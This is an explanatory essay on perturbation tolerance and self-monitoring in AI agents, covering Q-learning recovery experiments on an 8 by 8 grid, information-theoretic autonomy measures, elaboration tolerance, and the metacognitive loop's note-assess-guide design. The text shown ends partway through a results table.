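# Perturbation tolerance and self-monitoring in robust AI systems

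## Brittle agents and the concepts needed to study them

An artificial agent is brittle when it performs well on the tasks its designers planned for but fails outright when conditions differ even slightly. Perturbation tolerance is the opposite, the ability to return quickly to an expected level of performance after something changes in the world or in the agent itself. Such changes are ordinary. Sensors lose calibration, parts wear out, and people move obstacles. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis called brittleness perhaps the most important problem in AI. They proposed to address it through self-monitoring, in which an agent tracks its own performance, decisions or internal state while it runs, and adjusts itself when something looks wrong.

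*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the problem with two machines. One was a driverless vehicle in the Grand Challenge, a desert race organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The vehicle ran into a fence that its sensors did not detect, so it kept driving forward until people had to shut it down to keep its motors from burning out.

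Anderson and colleagues do not name the vehicle. My closest match, which is only a guess, is Team Caltech's entry in DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), which veered off course at mile 1.3, went through a fence and could not get back through it. Other entries failed in similar ways. The Golem Group's vehicle stopped on a steep hill at mile 5.2, in gear and with its engine running, because it did not apply enough throttle to climb. Another vehicle left the route at mile 0.75 and spent 90 minutes searching for it without moving. No entrant got further than 7.4 miles along the 142-mile course. A simple check for forward progress would have flagged all of these failures, but not necessarily fixed them. The Golem vehicle may have needed only more throttle, but self-monitoring alone cannot free a vehicle wedged on a bank of earth.

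The other machine was a satellite. Mission control commanded it to turn away from Earth and examine a distant star, but left out the command to turn back. This also pointed the communications dish away from Earth, so the satellite could no longer receive a correction. Mission control waited months for the orbit to bring the dish into a position where it could receive commands again.

On Anderson and colleagues' diagnosis, each machine lacked an expectation that the event would have violated. The vehicle needed the expectation that driving forward produces forward movement. The satellite needed a more general one, that satellites of its kind frequently receive messages from Earth. With those expectations, either machine might have detected a failure and begun looking for a way to recover. Both machines were being monitored externally by people. A DARPA control vehicle followed every entrant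 in the race, and mission control knew what had happened to the satellite but could not intervene, because the fault had also cut the only channel for doing so.

These two anecdotes are told in hindsight and cite no failure report. They make it plausible that a missing self-check can have serious consequences, but the claim under study is much stronger. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) states in its introduction that an adaptable agent must tolerate perturbations, and that this tolerance requires self-monitoring. Both steps come from earlier literature. The paper's own experiments address the related question of how far an agent's behaviour depends on its own memory and how far on its surroundings.

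### Two meanings of autonomy

That neighbouring matter goes by the name of autonomy, and the word causes trouble because two research traditions use it for different things.

Informational autonomy is the degree to which an agent's present internal state, rather than its environment, determines its next internal state. Ingel and colleagues start from the intuition that an autonomous agent has goals and behaviour that its surroundings do not immediately control. Operational autonomy is the degree to which a system pursues its goals without human intervention. Anderson and Perlis use this sense when they write that systems need autonomy to work where people cannot supervise them all the time.

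A system can have high operational autonomy and almost no informational autonomy, or the reverse. A street lamp with a light sensor may run for years without anyone touching it, but daylight alone determines whether it is on or off. A person has to set a kitchen timer every time, but each reading follows from the one before, whatever happens in the kitchen. The timer also shows why more informational autonomy need not mean a better agent. A machine that ignores its surroundings altogether would score very high, and so might a vehicle that keeps driving into a fence.

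### Agents that learn from reward

Much of the experimental work uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is whatever selects the actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the cycle between them in terms of an internal state, which this account will take to be whatever the agent carries from one time step to the next, such as the contents of its memory. A policy is the rule that turns the internal state into an action. The environment responds with an observation, and the agent combines that observation with its old internal state and its last action to form a new internal state:

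zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here z is the internal state, a the action, o the observation and SU the state-update function. An observation may reveal only part of the environment. For example, a robot in a maze receives an image of the corridor ahead, and several corridors may look alike.

The reward sets the target for the agent's learning procedure. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a single number that comes from the environment at each step and indicates how well the agent is doing. Murphy also presents a version in which the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its internal state with a goal. Either way, a reinforcement learner has a running measure of its own performance, which the vehicle at the fence apparently lacked. Whether it uses that measure for anything beyond ordinary learning depends on its design.

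Q-learning is one of the simplest of these methods, and Anderson and colleagues chose it for their experiments. They placed a learner in a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. The learner can move in four directions, so it keeps a table with one entry for each combination of square and move, 256 in all. An entry, written Q(s, a), estimates the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and the rewards that the action makes reachable later. After each move the learner revises the entry it has just used:

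Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

The reward for the move is r, and s′ is the state the learner lands in. The term max Q(s′, b) is the highest value in the table for any action b available there. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

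Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero and the learner steps into a corner with a reward of 10. The entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. Later, the learner moves from one square further back onto the square next to the corner that it had stepped from. This move has no reward, but it leads to a square with an entry of 5, so the entry for the move becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Value spreads backwards from the reward in this way, one square at a time, until the highest entries lead to the corner from every square on the grid.

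The same arithmetic lets the learner respond to a perturbation. Suppose the entry for the final move has reached 10, and the reward at the corner suddenly changes to −10. If we ignore anything beyond the corner, the next visit lowers the entry to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0, and the one after that lowers it to −5. The learner changes its estimate without a separate component that detects problems. However, the expression inside the outer brackets of the update compares an outcome with an expectation, which makes it a very small anomaly detector. The learner uses the difference to correct a single entry and then discards it, keeping no record of whether its overall performance is falling. If this counts as self-monitoring, almost every learning agent monitors itself, and describing an agent that way tells us little about it.

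A change in the other direction is harder for the learner to detect. If the reward in a corner changes from −10 to 10, the learner still avoids that corner because of the old values in its table, so it doesn't discover the change. Designers therefore add some exploration. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the learner takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest value in the table. Anderson and colleagues set ε to 0.05, or one random action in every twenty moves on average.

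The main theoretical guarantee for Q-learning also depends on exploration. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), Q-learning converges to the optimal values in the limit if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Anderson and colleagues add that the environment must stay the same during learning, or change slowly if a near-optimal result is enough. Neither version guarantees the quick recovery from abrupt change that perturbation tolerance requires.

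All of this assumes that learning continues. Freezing a policy means switching learning off, usually at the end of training, and letting the agent run with the rule it has. In Murphy's scheme, a separate algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, typically on a slower timescale than the agent's moment-to-moment activity. Freezing removes only that algorithm, so the agent's internal state keeps changing. An agent with a memory can therefore still react to a surprise after freezing, if training has given it a policy that uses the memory. A frozen Q-learner on the grid has no such memory. If the reward moves to the opposite corner, it will keep heading for the old corner, much as the vehicle kept heading for the fence.

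Ingel and colleagues freeze their agents because they are measuring the statistical relation between an agent's successive internal states, and the probabilities involved must stay constant during the measurement. They stop the learning at some point in training, analyse the policy, and may then resume the learning before the next measurement.

In Q-learning, "state" usually means the situation in the environment, which here is the square the learner stands on. Murphy notes that authors often use one letter for both the environment's state and the agent's internal state, which is harmless as long as the observation reveals everything relevant. Questions about informational autonomy must distinguish the two because they compare their influence.

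### Entropy and mutual information

The comparison needs a unit, and information theory supplies one, the bit. The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. One flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A series of n flips has an entropy of n bits (*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, 2021).

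Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once the value of another variable Y is known:

H(X | Y) = H(X, Y) − H(Y)

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that this knowledge brings:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is zero if the variables are independent. Conditional mutual information asks how much Y reveals about X for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

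I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Knowing Z can increase the information that Y gives about X. *Anatomy of a Bit* (James, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2011) gives an example with binary variables, which can be restated with coins and a lamp. Two fair coins, X and Y, are flipped, and a lamp, Z, lights up only if they land on different sides. The coins are independent, so learning Y leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about X, and I(X; Y) = 1 − 1 = 0. The lamp alone also gives no information about X, since a lit lamp is equally compatible with heads and tails, so H(X | Z) is still 1 bit. But the lamp and the second coin together determine the first coin, so H(X | Y, Z) = 0 and I(X; Y | Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

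*A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) points out that conditioning on Z can also lower the mutual information between X and Y, when Y and Z carry the same information about X. If X, Y and Z are all copies of the same fair coin flip, the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit, but it falls to 0 bits once Z is known.

Both patterns can occur in an agent. Suppose an agent has one bit of memory that flips whenever the environment shows a 1, and the environment shows 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The agent's present memory alone gives no information about its next memory, but it gives a full bit once the environment's state is known. Now suppose a second agent's memory only copies a switch that somebody set by a coin flip and then left alone. Its present memory gives 1 bit of information about its next memory, but 0 bits once the switch's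 position is known, because the memory contributes nothing of its own. An unconditional measure would therefore rate the copying agent as more autonomous, while a conditional measure would rate the flipping agent higher. The conditional measure also requires the environment's actual state. A researcher running the simulation can look this up, but the agent has only its observations.

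## What perturbation tolerance means and how it is measured

### From elaboration tolerance to perturbation tolerance

Perturbation tolerance grew out of elaboration tolerance, an older idea from symbolic AI, in which programs store facts as sentences in a formal language and draw inferences from them. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003), a revision of a 1998 paper, defines a formalism as elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify the facts they have expressed in it when new phenomena turn up or circumstances change. If they have to start over, the formalism has very little elaboration tolerance.

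McCarthy's test case is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. The usual computer version, which Saul Amarel proposed, describes each situation with three digits that count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, and a simple search finds a solution that takes eleven crossings.

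McCarthy then altered the puzzle in about twenty ways. In one variant there are four missionaries and four cannibals, which makes the crossing impossible. In another an oar lies on each bank, and the boat needs one oar to carry one person and both oars to carry two. An English speaker can describe either change in a sentence or two, and other people will agree on what the new puzzle is. Amarel's version can't be changed just by adding a sentence. The number three limits the set of possible situations and appears again in the calculation of who is on the far bank, so a programmer has to find and replace each occurrence. Representing the oars requires extra digits and new rules for moving. McCarthy likened such editing to brain surgery. He wanted a formal language in which adding the sentence would be enough, and acknowledged that he did not yet have one.

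Such a language would need nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Anyone who reads the original puzzle assumes that the boat is ready to use, and revises that assumption as soon as someone mentions the oars. A program would have to make the same default assumption and be able to withdraw it.

In 2006 Anderson and colleagues presented perturbation tolerance as an extension of elaboration tolerance. They summarise elaboration tolerance as the ease with which a reasoning agent can add and delete axioms, the statements that a formal reasoner takes as given. McCarthy's account is broader, since it also covers changing a number, giving a function another argument and splitting one category into two. The narrower wording probably comes from a chapter they cite, Amir's *Toward a Formalization of Elaboration Tolerance: Adding and Deleting Axioms* (2001).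 Anderson and colleagues extended the idea because an agent may contain much besides a formal reasoner. When a robot's sensor drifts or a learner's table of values goes out of date, a new axiom may not help, and some other component has to change.

Their definition therefore covers any change in the world or in the agent that affects the agent's performance, meaning any measurable aspect of its operation, and it requires the agent to recover quickly. McCarthy asks how much effort it takes to revise a program's facts once somebody knows what has changed. Perturbation tolerance shifts that work from people to the agent. Perturbations usually come unannounced, so the agent has to cope before anyone tells it what happened, and its recovery time is part of the result.

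The definition doesn't specify the measure of performance, the level that counts as expected or the delay that counts as quick. Researchers have to choose all three, and an agent may pass under one set of choices and fail under another.

### Recovery and invariance

An agent can be robust through recovery, where its performance falls and then returns, or through invariance, where its performance never falls. Suppose two hospital robots each deliver ten meals an hour, one steering by camera and the other following a magnetic strip in the floor. When the corridor lights fail, the camera robot slows to two meals an hour while it learns to steer by its distance sensors. After three hours it is back to ten, with the lights still off. The strip robot keeps delivering ten meals an hour because it doesn't use light. If a cleaner then tears up part of the strip, the strip robot stops at the gap until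 somebody fetches it.

The darkness affected the camera robot's performance, but the robot recovered. The strip robot was invariant to the darkness because the change did not affect anything it relied on. It had no means of recovering from any disturbance, and its steady performance in the dark did not indicate how it would respond to a different change.

Read literally, the 2006 definition doesn't count a change as a perturbation unless it affects performance, so no agent can be invariant to a perturbation. The power failure was therefore a perturbation for the camera robot but not for the strip robot. A more practical way to compare agents is to expose them all to the same event and record whether their performance falls and whether it recovers.

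In much of the current literature, robustness means invariance. The international standard ISO/IEC 25059, as the software-quality site arc42 quotes it, defines the robustness of an AI system as the degree to which it can maintain its functional correctness under any circumstances. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise treats language-model agents as robust if they perform comparably when tools fail, data formats change or users reword a request. Resilience is usually the broader term. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a standard on systems resilience, uses it to cover avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. Some recent work tracks recovery separately. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which tests language-model agents on scientific problems, reports that of the perturbation effects that lasted beyond their first turn, only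 17.1% later disappeared.

Even the word tolerance can mean invariance. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021) gives the example of a drone that has to observe a building without being in the same place as a guard drone, which is assumed to circle the building clockwise. One controller keeps the drone two steps behind the guard. This fails if the guard turns round, because the two drones then fly towards each other. Another controller keeps the drone in one location most of the time and lets it visit a second location only when the guard is at a particular place. This avoids capture whichever way the guard flies, so only this controller is tolerant by the paper's definition. Recovery is useful when a temporary loss is acceptable, as in the experiments of Anderson and colleagues, but in the drone example a single capture is already a failure.

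### Measuring recovery on a grid

Anderson and colleagues first measured how an ordinary Q-learner copes with change on the 8 by 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. They write the rewards as a pair, so [10, −10] means one corner gives 10 and the other gives −10. After reaching either corner, the learner restarted on a random square among the 62 without a reward. The learner spent 10,000 steps in one world, enough to learn a very good but not optimal policy. At step 10,001 the rewards changed abruptly, and the learner continued for another 10,000 steps. It kept learning throughout.

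The six starting worlds were [10, −10], [25, 5], [35, 15], [19, 21], [15, 35] and [5, 25]. The rewards after the change came from the same list, with [−10, 10] in place of [10, −10]. Without duplicates, these combinations gave 22 perturbations. The paper does not specify which cases it treats as duplicates, but counting mirror images once and ignoring the small difference between 19 and 21 leaves 22. Anderson and colleagues ran each case 20 times and averaged the results.

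They scored performance as a ratio:

performance = actual average reward per step / ideal average reward per step

The ideal is what a learner with an optimal policy would earn in the same world. It is calculated by finding the better corner to head for from each square, then dividing the reward by the average number of steps to that corner. In the world [10, −10], the learner should head for the 10 from every square, which takes 7 steps on average, so the ideal is 10/7 = 1.43. In [25, 5] it is 25/7 = 3.57, because by this calculation the 5 is never worth collecting. In [35, 15] it is 5.69, which is more than 35/7 = 5, because a learner that starts close to the 15 does better to take it.

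The score has to be a ratio because the perturbation changes how much reward is available. If [35, 15] becomes [25, 5], even a perfect learner's reward falls by 37%, from 5.69 to 3.57 per step. Measured by raw reward, a learner that had recovered would look as though it hadn't.

Raw reward can also rise when a learner fails to adapt to a change. Suppose a learner in the world [10, −10] has settled on the corner with 10, and the world changes to [15, 35]. If it keeps going to the same corner, its reward per step rises from 1.43 to 15/7 = 2.14, ignoring random moves. But the ideal is now 5.69, so its score drops from 1 to 0.38.

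In practice the learner cannot reach a score of 1, because its exploration rate of 0.05 makes some of its moves random. In the paper's graphs, the score at each step covers the 200 steps that follow, so the curve can start to fall up to 200 steps before the rewards change.

Across all runs, the standard Q-learner averaged 0.530 over the 10,000 steps after the change. It averaged 0.60 over the last 2,000 steps, and therefore about 0.51 over the first 8,000, so it was recovering slowly. Anderson and colleagues also tried two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, and describe their performance after perturbations as very similar.

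An average over 10,000 steps is an indirect measure of recovery. A learner that scores 0.7 before the change, drops to 0 for 2,000 steps and then returns to 0.7 averages 0.56 after the change. A learner that drops from 0.7 to 0.56 and stays there has the same average, although it has not recovered. To tell them apart, one has to look at the whole curve, or at least compare the final steps with the level before the change.

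The grid is also a very simple world, with only four moves that lead to a reward, two into each corner. Anderson and colleagues chose it because they assumed that recovery becomes harder as a world becomes more complex. If so, a problem that appears even on this grid is probably common. This working assumption, as they call it, is plausible, but the grid experiments do not test it.

### Grading the perturbations

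Some of the 22 changes disrupted the learner far more than others. To compare them, Anderson and colleagues devised a formula for the degree of a perturbation:

D = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares on which the best direction changes. On each square, the policy moves the learner towards one corner (up or left) or the other (down or right). If the best direction reverses on every square, T is 64 and the first term is 4. V⁺ is the number of rewards that change from negative to positive, and V⁻ is the number that change from positive to negative.

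V⁺ has the largest weight because the learner avoids a corner that used to be harmful and can find the new reward only through a random move. Two squares adjoin each corner, and a restart puts the learner on one of them with a probability of 2/62, or 1 in 31. Its chance of then moving into the corner at random is 0.05 × 1/4, or 1 in 80. The learner therefore finds the reward about once in 2,500 restarts, ignoring the rarer cases in which it strays there from further away. A learner that collects the other reward every seven steps restarts about 1,400 times in 10,000 steps, so it could easily miss the change for the rest of the run.

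A reward that turns negative causes a different problem. The learner soon learns that the final move into the corner is harmful, but the entries for squares further away still have their old high values. It therefore wastes time moving towards the corner and turning away when it gets close, until the lower values have spread back through its table.

The table below works out the degree for four of the changes in the experiment.

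| Change of rewards | T | V⁺ | V⁻ | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, −10] to [−10, 10] | 64 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| [25, 5] to [5, 25] | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
| [10, −10] to [25, 5] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 |
| [19, 21] to [21, 19] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses Anderson and colleagues' count of zero changes of direction. Strictly speaking, eight squares are equally far from both corners, and the better destination switches on those squares. Counting them would raise the degree to 0.5.

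Across the 22 cases, the learner's average score after a perturbation tended to be lower when the degree of the perturbation was higher (correlation −0.85, p < 0.01). A straight line through the points would account for about 72% of the variation in the scores. However, Anderson and colleagues devised the weights for these same 22 cases and did not test the formula on new ones. They explain why a change from negative to positive should count for more, but not why it should count exactly three times as much. The cases also overlap, since they all combine the same few reward pairs. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the formula describes this experiment than that it would predict the difficulty of another.

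The third row of the table shows a weakness in the formula. When [10, −10] becomes [25, 5], the learner should keep going to the same corner as before. It will probably not detect that the other corner has become positive, but this does not reduce its reward, because the 5 is not worth collecting. The formula still gives this change a degree of 3, only one less than the change from [25, 5] to [5, 25], which reverses the best direction on every square.

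The weights also reflect how this learner explores. An agent that regularly revisited places it had avoided would find a newly positive reward much sooner, so a weight of 3 would be too high for that agent. The degree therefore measures how hard a change is specifically for a Q-learner with a low exploration rate.

### Robustness and resilience in power-grid control

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) measures invariance and recovery separately. It covers reinforcement-learning agents for congestion management, which means keeping power lines from carrying more current than they should. The European Union's AI Act requires robustness and resilience in high-risk sectors but does not detail how to assess them, and the paper proposes a way to do so.

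The tests run in Grid2Op, a simulated power grid. A separate program, called a perturbation agent, alters the data the controlling agent receives. It can imitate natural disturbances or a deliberate attack, but it does not change the actual state of the grid. Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness by stability and by the perturbation's impact on the agent's reward. These measure invariance, since an agent whose behaviour and reward did not change would score best. Their measure of resilience is the agent's recovery, which is close to perturbation tolerance in the 2006 sense. They conclude that their framework can identify an agent's vulnerabilities and help improve both robustness and resilience.

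A simplified formula, which is not the study's own, shows how the two kinds of measure can disagree. Let R₀(t) be the reward at step t with correct data, and R(t) the reward at the same step with altered data. The loss at that step is

L(t) = R₀(t) − R(t)

An invariance score can use the largest loss in any step, and a recovery score can use the number of steps until the loss returns to zero. Suppose two controllers each earn 100 per step with correct data. Once the data change, controller A earns 60, then 80, then 100 again, while controller B earns 90 at every step. A's largest loss is 40 and B's is 10, so B is closer to invariance. But A recovers by the third step, and B never does. If we compare total losses instead, which controller is better depends on when the test stops. After four steps A has lost 60 and B has lost 40, but after ten steps A's total is still 60 and B's is 100. The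 average score in the grid-world experiment depends on the length of the run in the same way.

The two studies also perturb different things. On the 8 by 8 grid, the world changes, and the best policy often changes with it. A learner that behaved as before when [25, 5] became [5, 25] would earn only a fifth of the ideal. In the power-grid tests, only the data change, so the right action at the moment of the disturbance is the same as with correct data. Stable behaviour is therefore a reasonable goal there, and a run with correct data is a fair standard of comparison.

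Recovery may not mean the same thing in the two settings either. The new rewards on the 8 by 8 grid are permanent, so any improvement must come from the learner. If a fault in a controller's data is brief, performance may return because the fault has ended. The controller may also have worsened the state of the grid it controls by acting on false readings, and correct data would not undo that at once. A recovery time is hard to interpret without the length of the disturbance.

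A working agent could not calculate either score. The ratio on the 8 by 8 grid requires the true rewards in both corners, and the comparison on the power grid requires a second run in which nothing went wrong. Both are forms of external monitoring by a researcher with access to the simulation. The agent can judge its rewards only against its past experience. The learner whose income rises from 1.43 to 2.14 would therefore notice a problem only if it treated unexpectedly good rewards, as well as bad ones, as anomalies.

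## The metacognitive loop and its reinforcement-learning tests

An agent can treat an unexpectedly good reward as an anomaly only if it has a record of what it expected and a component that checks the record. The metacognitive loop provides both. It runs alongside the parts of an agent that choose actions and intervenes when an expectation fails. Anderson and Perlis proposed it in 2005 as a general remedy for brittleness, and in 2006 Anderson and colleagues added it to the Q-learner on the 8 by 8 grid.

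### Note, assess, guide

The loop has three steps. The first, note, compares expectations with observations and reports an anomaly whenever they disagree. Anderson and colleagues recommend setting expectations for single components, for each action and for the whole system. For a delivery robot, these could be that each wheel motor draws a certain current, that the robot's position changes when it drives, and that its battery lasts until evening.

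According to *The Metacognitive Loop* (Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, 2010), the designer provides the initial expectations, and the system can then adjust them or learn new ones. The Q-learners on the grid learn theirs from experience. This saves the designer work, but the agent also learns to expect any faults present during learning, so a robot whose wheel has dragged since its first day would expect it to drag.

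The second step, assess, estimates the anomaly's type, severity and probable cause. In the 2005 version, the loop looks the anomaly up in a stored list of types, each with its own possible responses, and chooses a response based on the time available and other factors. If no type matches, the loop uses a general response, such as asking for help, trial and error, or giving up.

The third step, guide, puts the chosen response into effect. The response may be simple, such as adding one belief, or slow, such as retraining a neural network that controls how a robot moves. The loop continues to monitor while the response runs, and tries another if the anomaly persists. To guard against its own delays, the loop also treats too much time without progress on a goal as a new anomaly, and must then abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help.

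The design rests on the hypothesis that a small number of strategies will handle the vast majority of problems. Haidarian and colleagues list nine: give up, ask for help, try again, ignore the anomaly, make small random changes, confirm the data, check the equipment, shut down, and start training. Most of these require no diagnosis, so a short list could cover many different problems. The vehicle at the fence could have stopped its motors without any information about the fence, but that would only have prevented damage. Giving up, ignoring the anomaly, and shutting down do not restore performance, so they do not make an agent perturbation tolerant.

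### Contradictions in active logic

One early implementation of the loop uses active logic, a formalism for reasoning that Perlis and his colleagues had been developing since the late 1980s. Active logic addresses a problem with classical logic, in which a single contradiction can be used to prove any statement. Suppose a program believes both that a bridge is open and that it is not open. From the first belief it can infer that either the bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese, because an "or" statement is true if one of its parts is. The second belief rules out the first part of that statement, so the program can infer that the moon is made of cheese.

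An agent in a changing world can hardly avoid contradictions, because new sensor readings will eventually conflict with its stored beliefs. It also can't rule them out in advance, because no general procedure can determine whether a sufficiently expressive reasoner's beliefs are consistent.

Active logic makes every inference take time. The agent's store of beliefs includes the current step number, which a clock rule raises by one at each step. If the store contains A and "if A then B" at step i, the conclusion appears at the next step:

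i: A, A → B

i + 1: B

Beliefs carry over from step to step by default, but the default does not apply to a belief that another one directly contradicts. A further rule produces a record of the conflict, with ¬P standing for "not P":

i: P, ¬P

i + 1: Contra(i, P, ¬P)

The store contains only what the agent has inferred so far. By the time the record of a contradiction appears, the agent has drawn at most one step of conclusions from the two conflicting beliefs. It can then stop using both beliefs until it has found out which is wrong.

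Anderson and Perlis use the same rule to detect failed expectations. In their example, B is waiting in a restaurant for A, who should arrive at noon, and each step of reasoning takes a minute. At 12:00 B believes "I do not see A" but expects to see A at that time. Another rule turns an expectation into an assertion once it falls due, so by 12:02 B also believes "I see A". At 12:03 the conflict rule records the contradiction. B's list of anomaly types includes missed appointments, for which the first listed response is to phone the other person.

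The rule detects only direct contradictions, meaning a statement together with its exact negation. Suppose an agent believes that every train in Boston is late, that the Metroliner is in Boston, and that the Metroliner is on time. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the rule detects no contradiction until the agent infers that the Metroliner is late. Anderson and Perlis accept this limitation, arguing that an indirect contradiction that matters will probably lead to a direct one eventually, and that an agent can only work with the conclusions it has reached so far. Their argument is reasonable for a conversation or a lunch appointment, but it sets no limit on how long an agent may act on inconsistent beliefs before detecting them.

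### A dialogue system that asks about unknown words

The group also added the loop to TRAINS-96, a program that dispatches simulated trains in response to typed English. Suppose a user asks for the Boston train to go to New York, and the program picks one of several trains in Boston. The user says no and repeats the request. The original program sends the same train again. The enhanced version records how it matched the words to a particular train, so when it detects that the user has rejected an action and then requested it again, it can trace the problem to its interpretation of "the Boston train". It then picks a different train, or asks for the train's name if there is no other in Boston.

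A later dialogue system called ALFRED handles unknown words. If a user asks it to send the Metro to Boston, the word "Metro" violates an expectation that every word will be in the system's dictionary. ALFRED replies that it doesn't know the word and asks what it means, whereas the original system would only have reported that it could not process the request. Once the user explains that "Metro" is another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED carries out the request. ALFRED also has an expectation about how soon users will answer. If a user stays silent, it repeats its question, then asks whether everything is all right, and finally stops expecting a reply.

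Anderson and colleagues call an unknown word a barrier perturbation, because the task cannot continue until the system deals with it. Since inaction guarantees failure, there is little risk that intervening will do more harm than doing nothing. The published accounts report that the systems handle these conversations, but give no success rates over a larger set, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it helps.

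### When the loop pays

Most perturbations are not barriers, and the loop can then make performance worse. It may miss a real change, react to a change that never happened, or choose a bad response. Anderson and colleagues state that the loop improves performance when

D × V > F × I

D is the number of perturbations that the loop correctly detects in a given period, and V is the average performance gained by intervening after one of them. F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average performance lost to the intervention each one triggers. Both V and I are measured as the area between the curves of performance over time with and without the intervention.

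In this invented example, the world changes three times over 10,000 steps, and the loop detects two of the changes. Each time, its response raises the agent's score by 0.3 per step for 2,000 steps, so V is 600. The loop also raises three false alarms. Each triggers unnecessary relearning, which lowers the score by 0.4 per step for 500 steps, so I is 200. The detections add 2 × 600 = 1,200 to the total score and the false alarms subtract 3 × 200 = 600, for a net gain of 600, or 0.06 per step.

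Now the designer makes the loop more sensitive. It detects all three changes, but false alarms rise to 12. The detections add 1,800 and the false alarms subtract 2,400, so the agent would do better without the loop. If the loop checks its expectations at each of 1,400 rewards, 12 false alarms are an error rate of less than 1%. When real changes are rare, even a low error rate can lose more than the detections gain. A milder response would also help. If each false alarm subtracted only 50, the 12 would subtract 600, and the more sensitive loop would be worth having.

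A running agent cannot check this condition itself, because doing so requires knowing which of its alarms were false and how it would have performed without each intervention. A researcher can estimate both by running the same simulation with and without the loop.

Anderson and colleagues also try to account for the computation a system uses. They multiply total performance, including the loop's gains and losses, by Q/R, where R is the resources used and Q is the value of a unit of performance relative to a unit of resources. In their example, a unit of performance is worth ten units of resources. One system gets 1 unit of performance from 1 unit of resources, another gets 2 from 10, and they conclude that the second is worth twice as much as the first. But Q is 10 for both systems, so their formula scores the first 10 and the second 2. Subtracting the cost of resources from the value of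 performance makes more sense. At their prices of $1.00 for a unit of performance and $0.10 for a unit of resources, the first system nets $0.90 and the second $1.00. The mistake makes little difference on the grid, where the loop needs almost no extra computation.

### Five loops for the Q-learner

Anderson and colleagues built five versions of the loop and ran each through the same 22 reward changes as the standard learner. All five wait for three anomalies before they respond.

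| Version | What counts as an anomaly | Response after three anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The expected reward does not arrive; this must happen three times in a row | Discard the policy and start learning again |
| Sensitive | An unexpected reward; three times the expected number of steps between rewards; or average reward per step down to 85% of the expected level | Discard the policy and start learning again |
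| Steady exploration | As for sensitive | Set the exploration rate to 0.8 for 2,000 steps, then return it to 0.05 |
| Decaying exploration | As for sensitive | Set the exploration rate to 0.8 and lower it evenly to 0.05 over 2,000 steps |
| Sophisticated | An unexpected reward; three times the average number of steps to a reward; or performance below 80% of the expected level | Add up the severity of the three anomalies and choose between discarding the policy and exploring more |

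The sophisticated version is the only one with a real assess step. It gives each anomaly a severity:

| Anomaly | Severity |
|---|---|
| Too many steps to a reward, or performance too low | 2 |
| Reward changes from negative to positive | 4 |
| Reward changes from positive to negative, and was expected to be above average | 4 |
| Reward changes from positive to negative, and was not expected to be above average | 2 |
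| Reward keeps its sign, was expected to be above average, and is less than 75% of what was expected | 3 |
| Any other unexpected reward that keeps its sign | 1 |

If the three severities add up to more than 7, the loop discards the policy. Otherwise it raises the exploration rate by a tenth of the total and lets the rate decay over 2,000 steps. For example, if the rewards change from [35, 15] to [5, 25] and the learner goes to the first corner three times, it expects 35 each time and receives 5. Each visit has a severity of 3, so the total is 9 and the loop discards the policy. If [19, 21] becomes [21, 19], each surprise has a severity of only 1, so the loop raises the exploration rate by 0.3. Slow or low rewards alone never cause the loop to discard the policy, because three such anomalies add up to 6.

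Two further rules keep this version from reacting too often. After a slow-reward or low-reward anomaly, it ignores further anomalies of either kind for 50 steps. It also waits 2,000 steps after each response before responding again.

### What the scores show

The scores below are fractions of the ideal reward, averaged over all 22 changes. Anderson and colleagues give figures from the last 2,000 steps for only four of the learners.

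| Version | All 10,000 steps after the change | Last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learner, no loop | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
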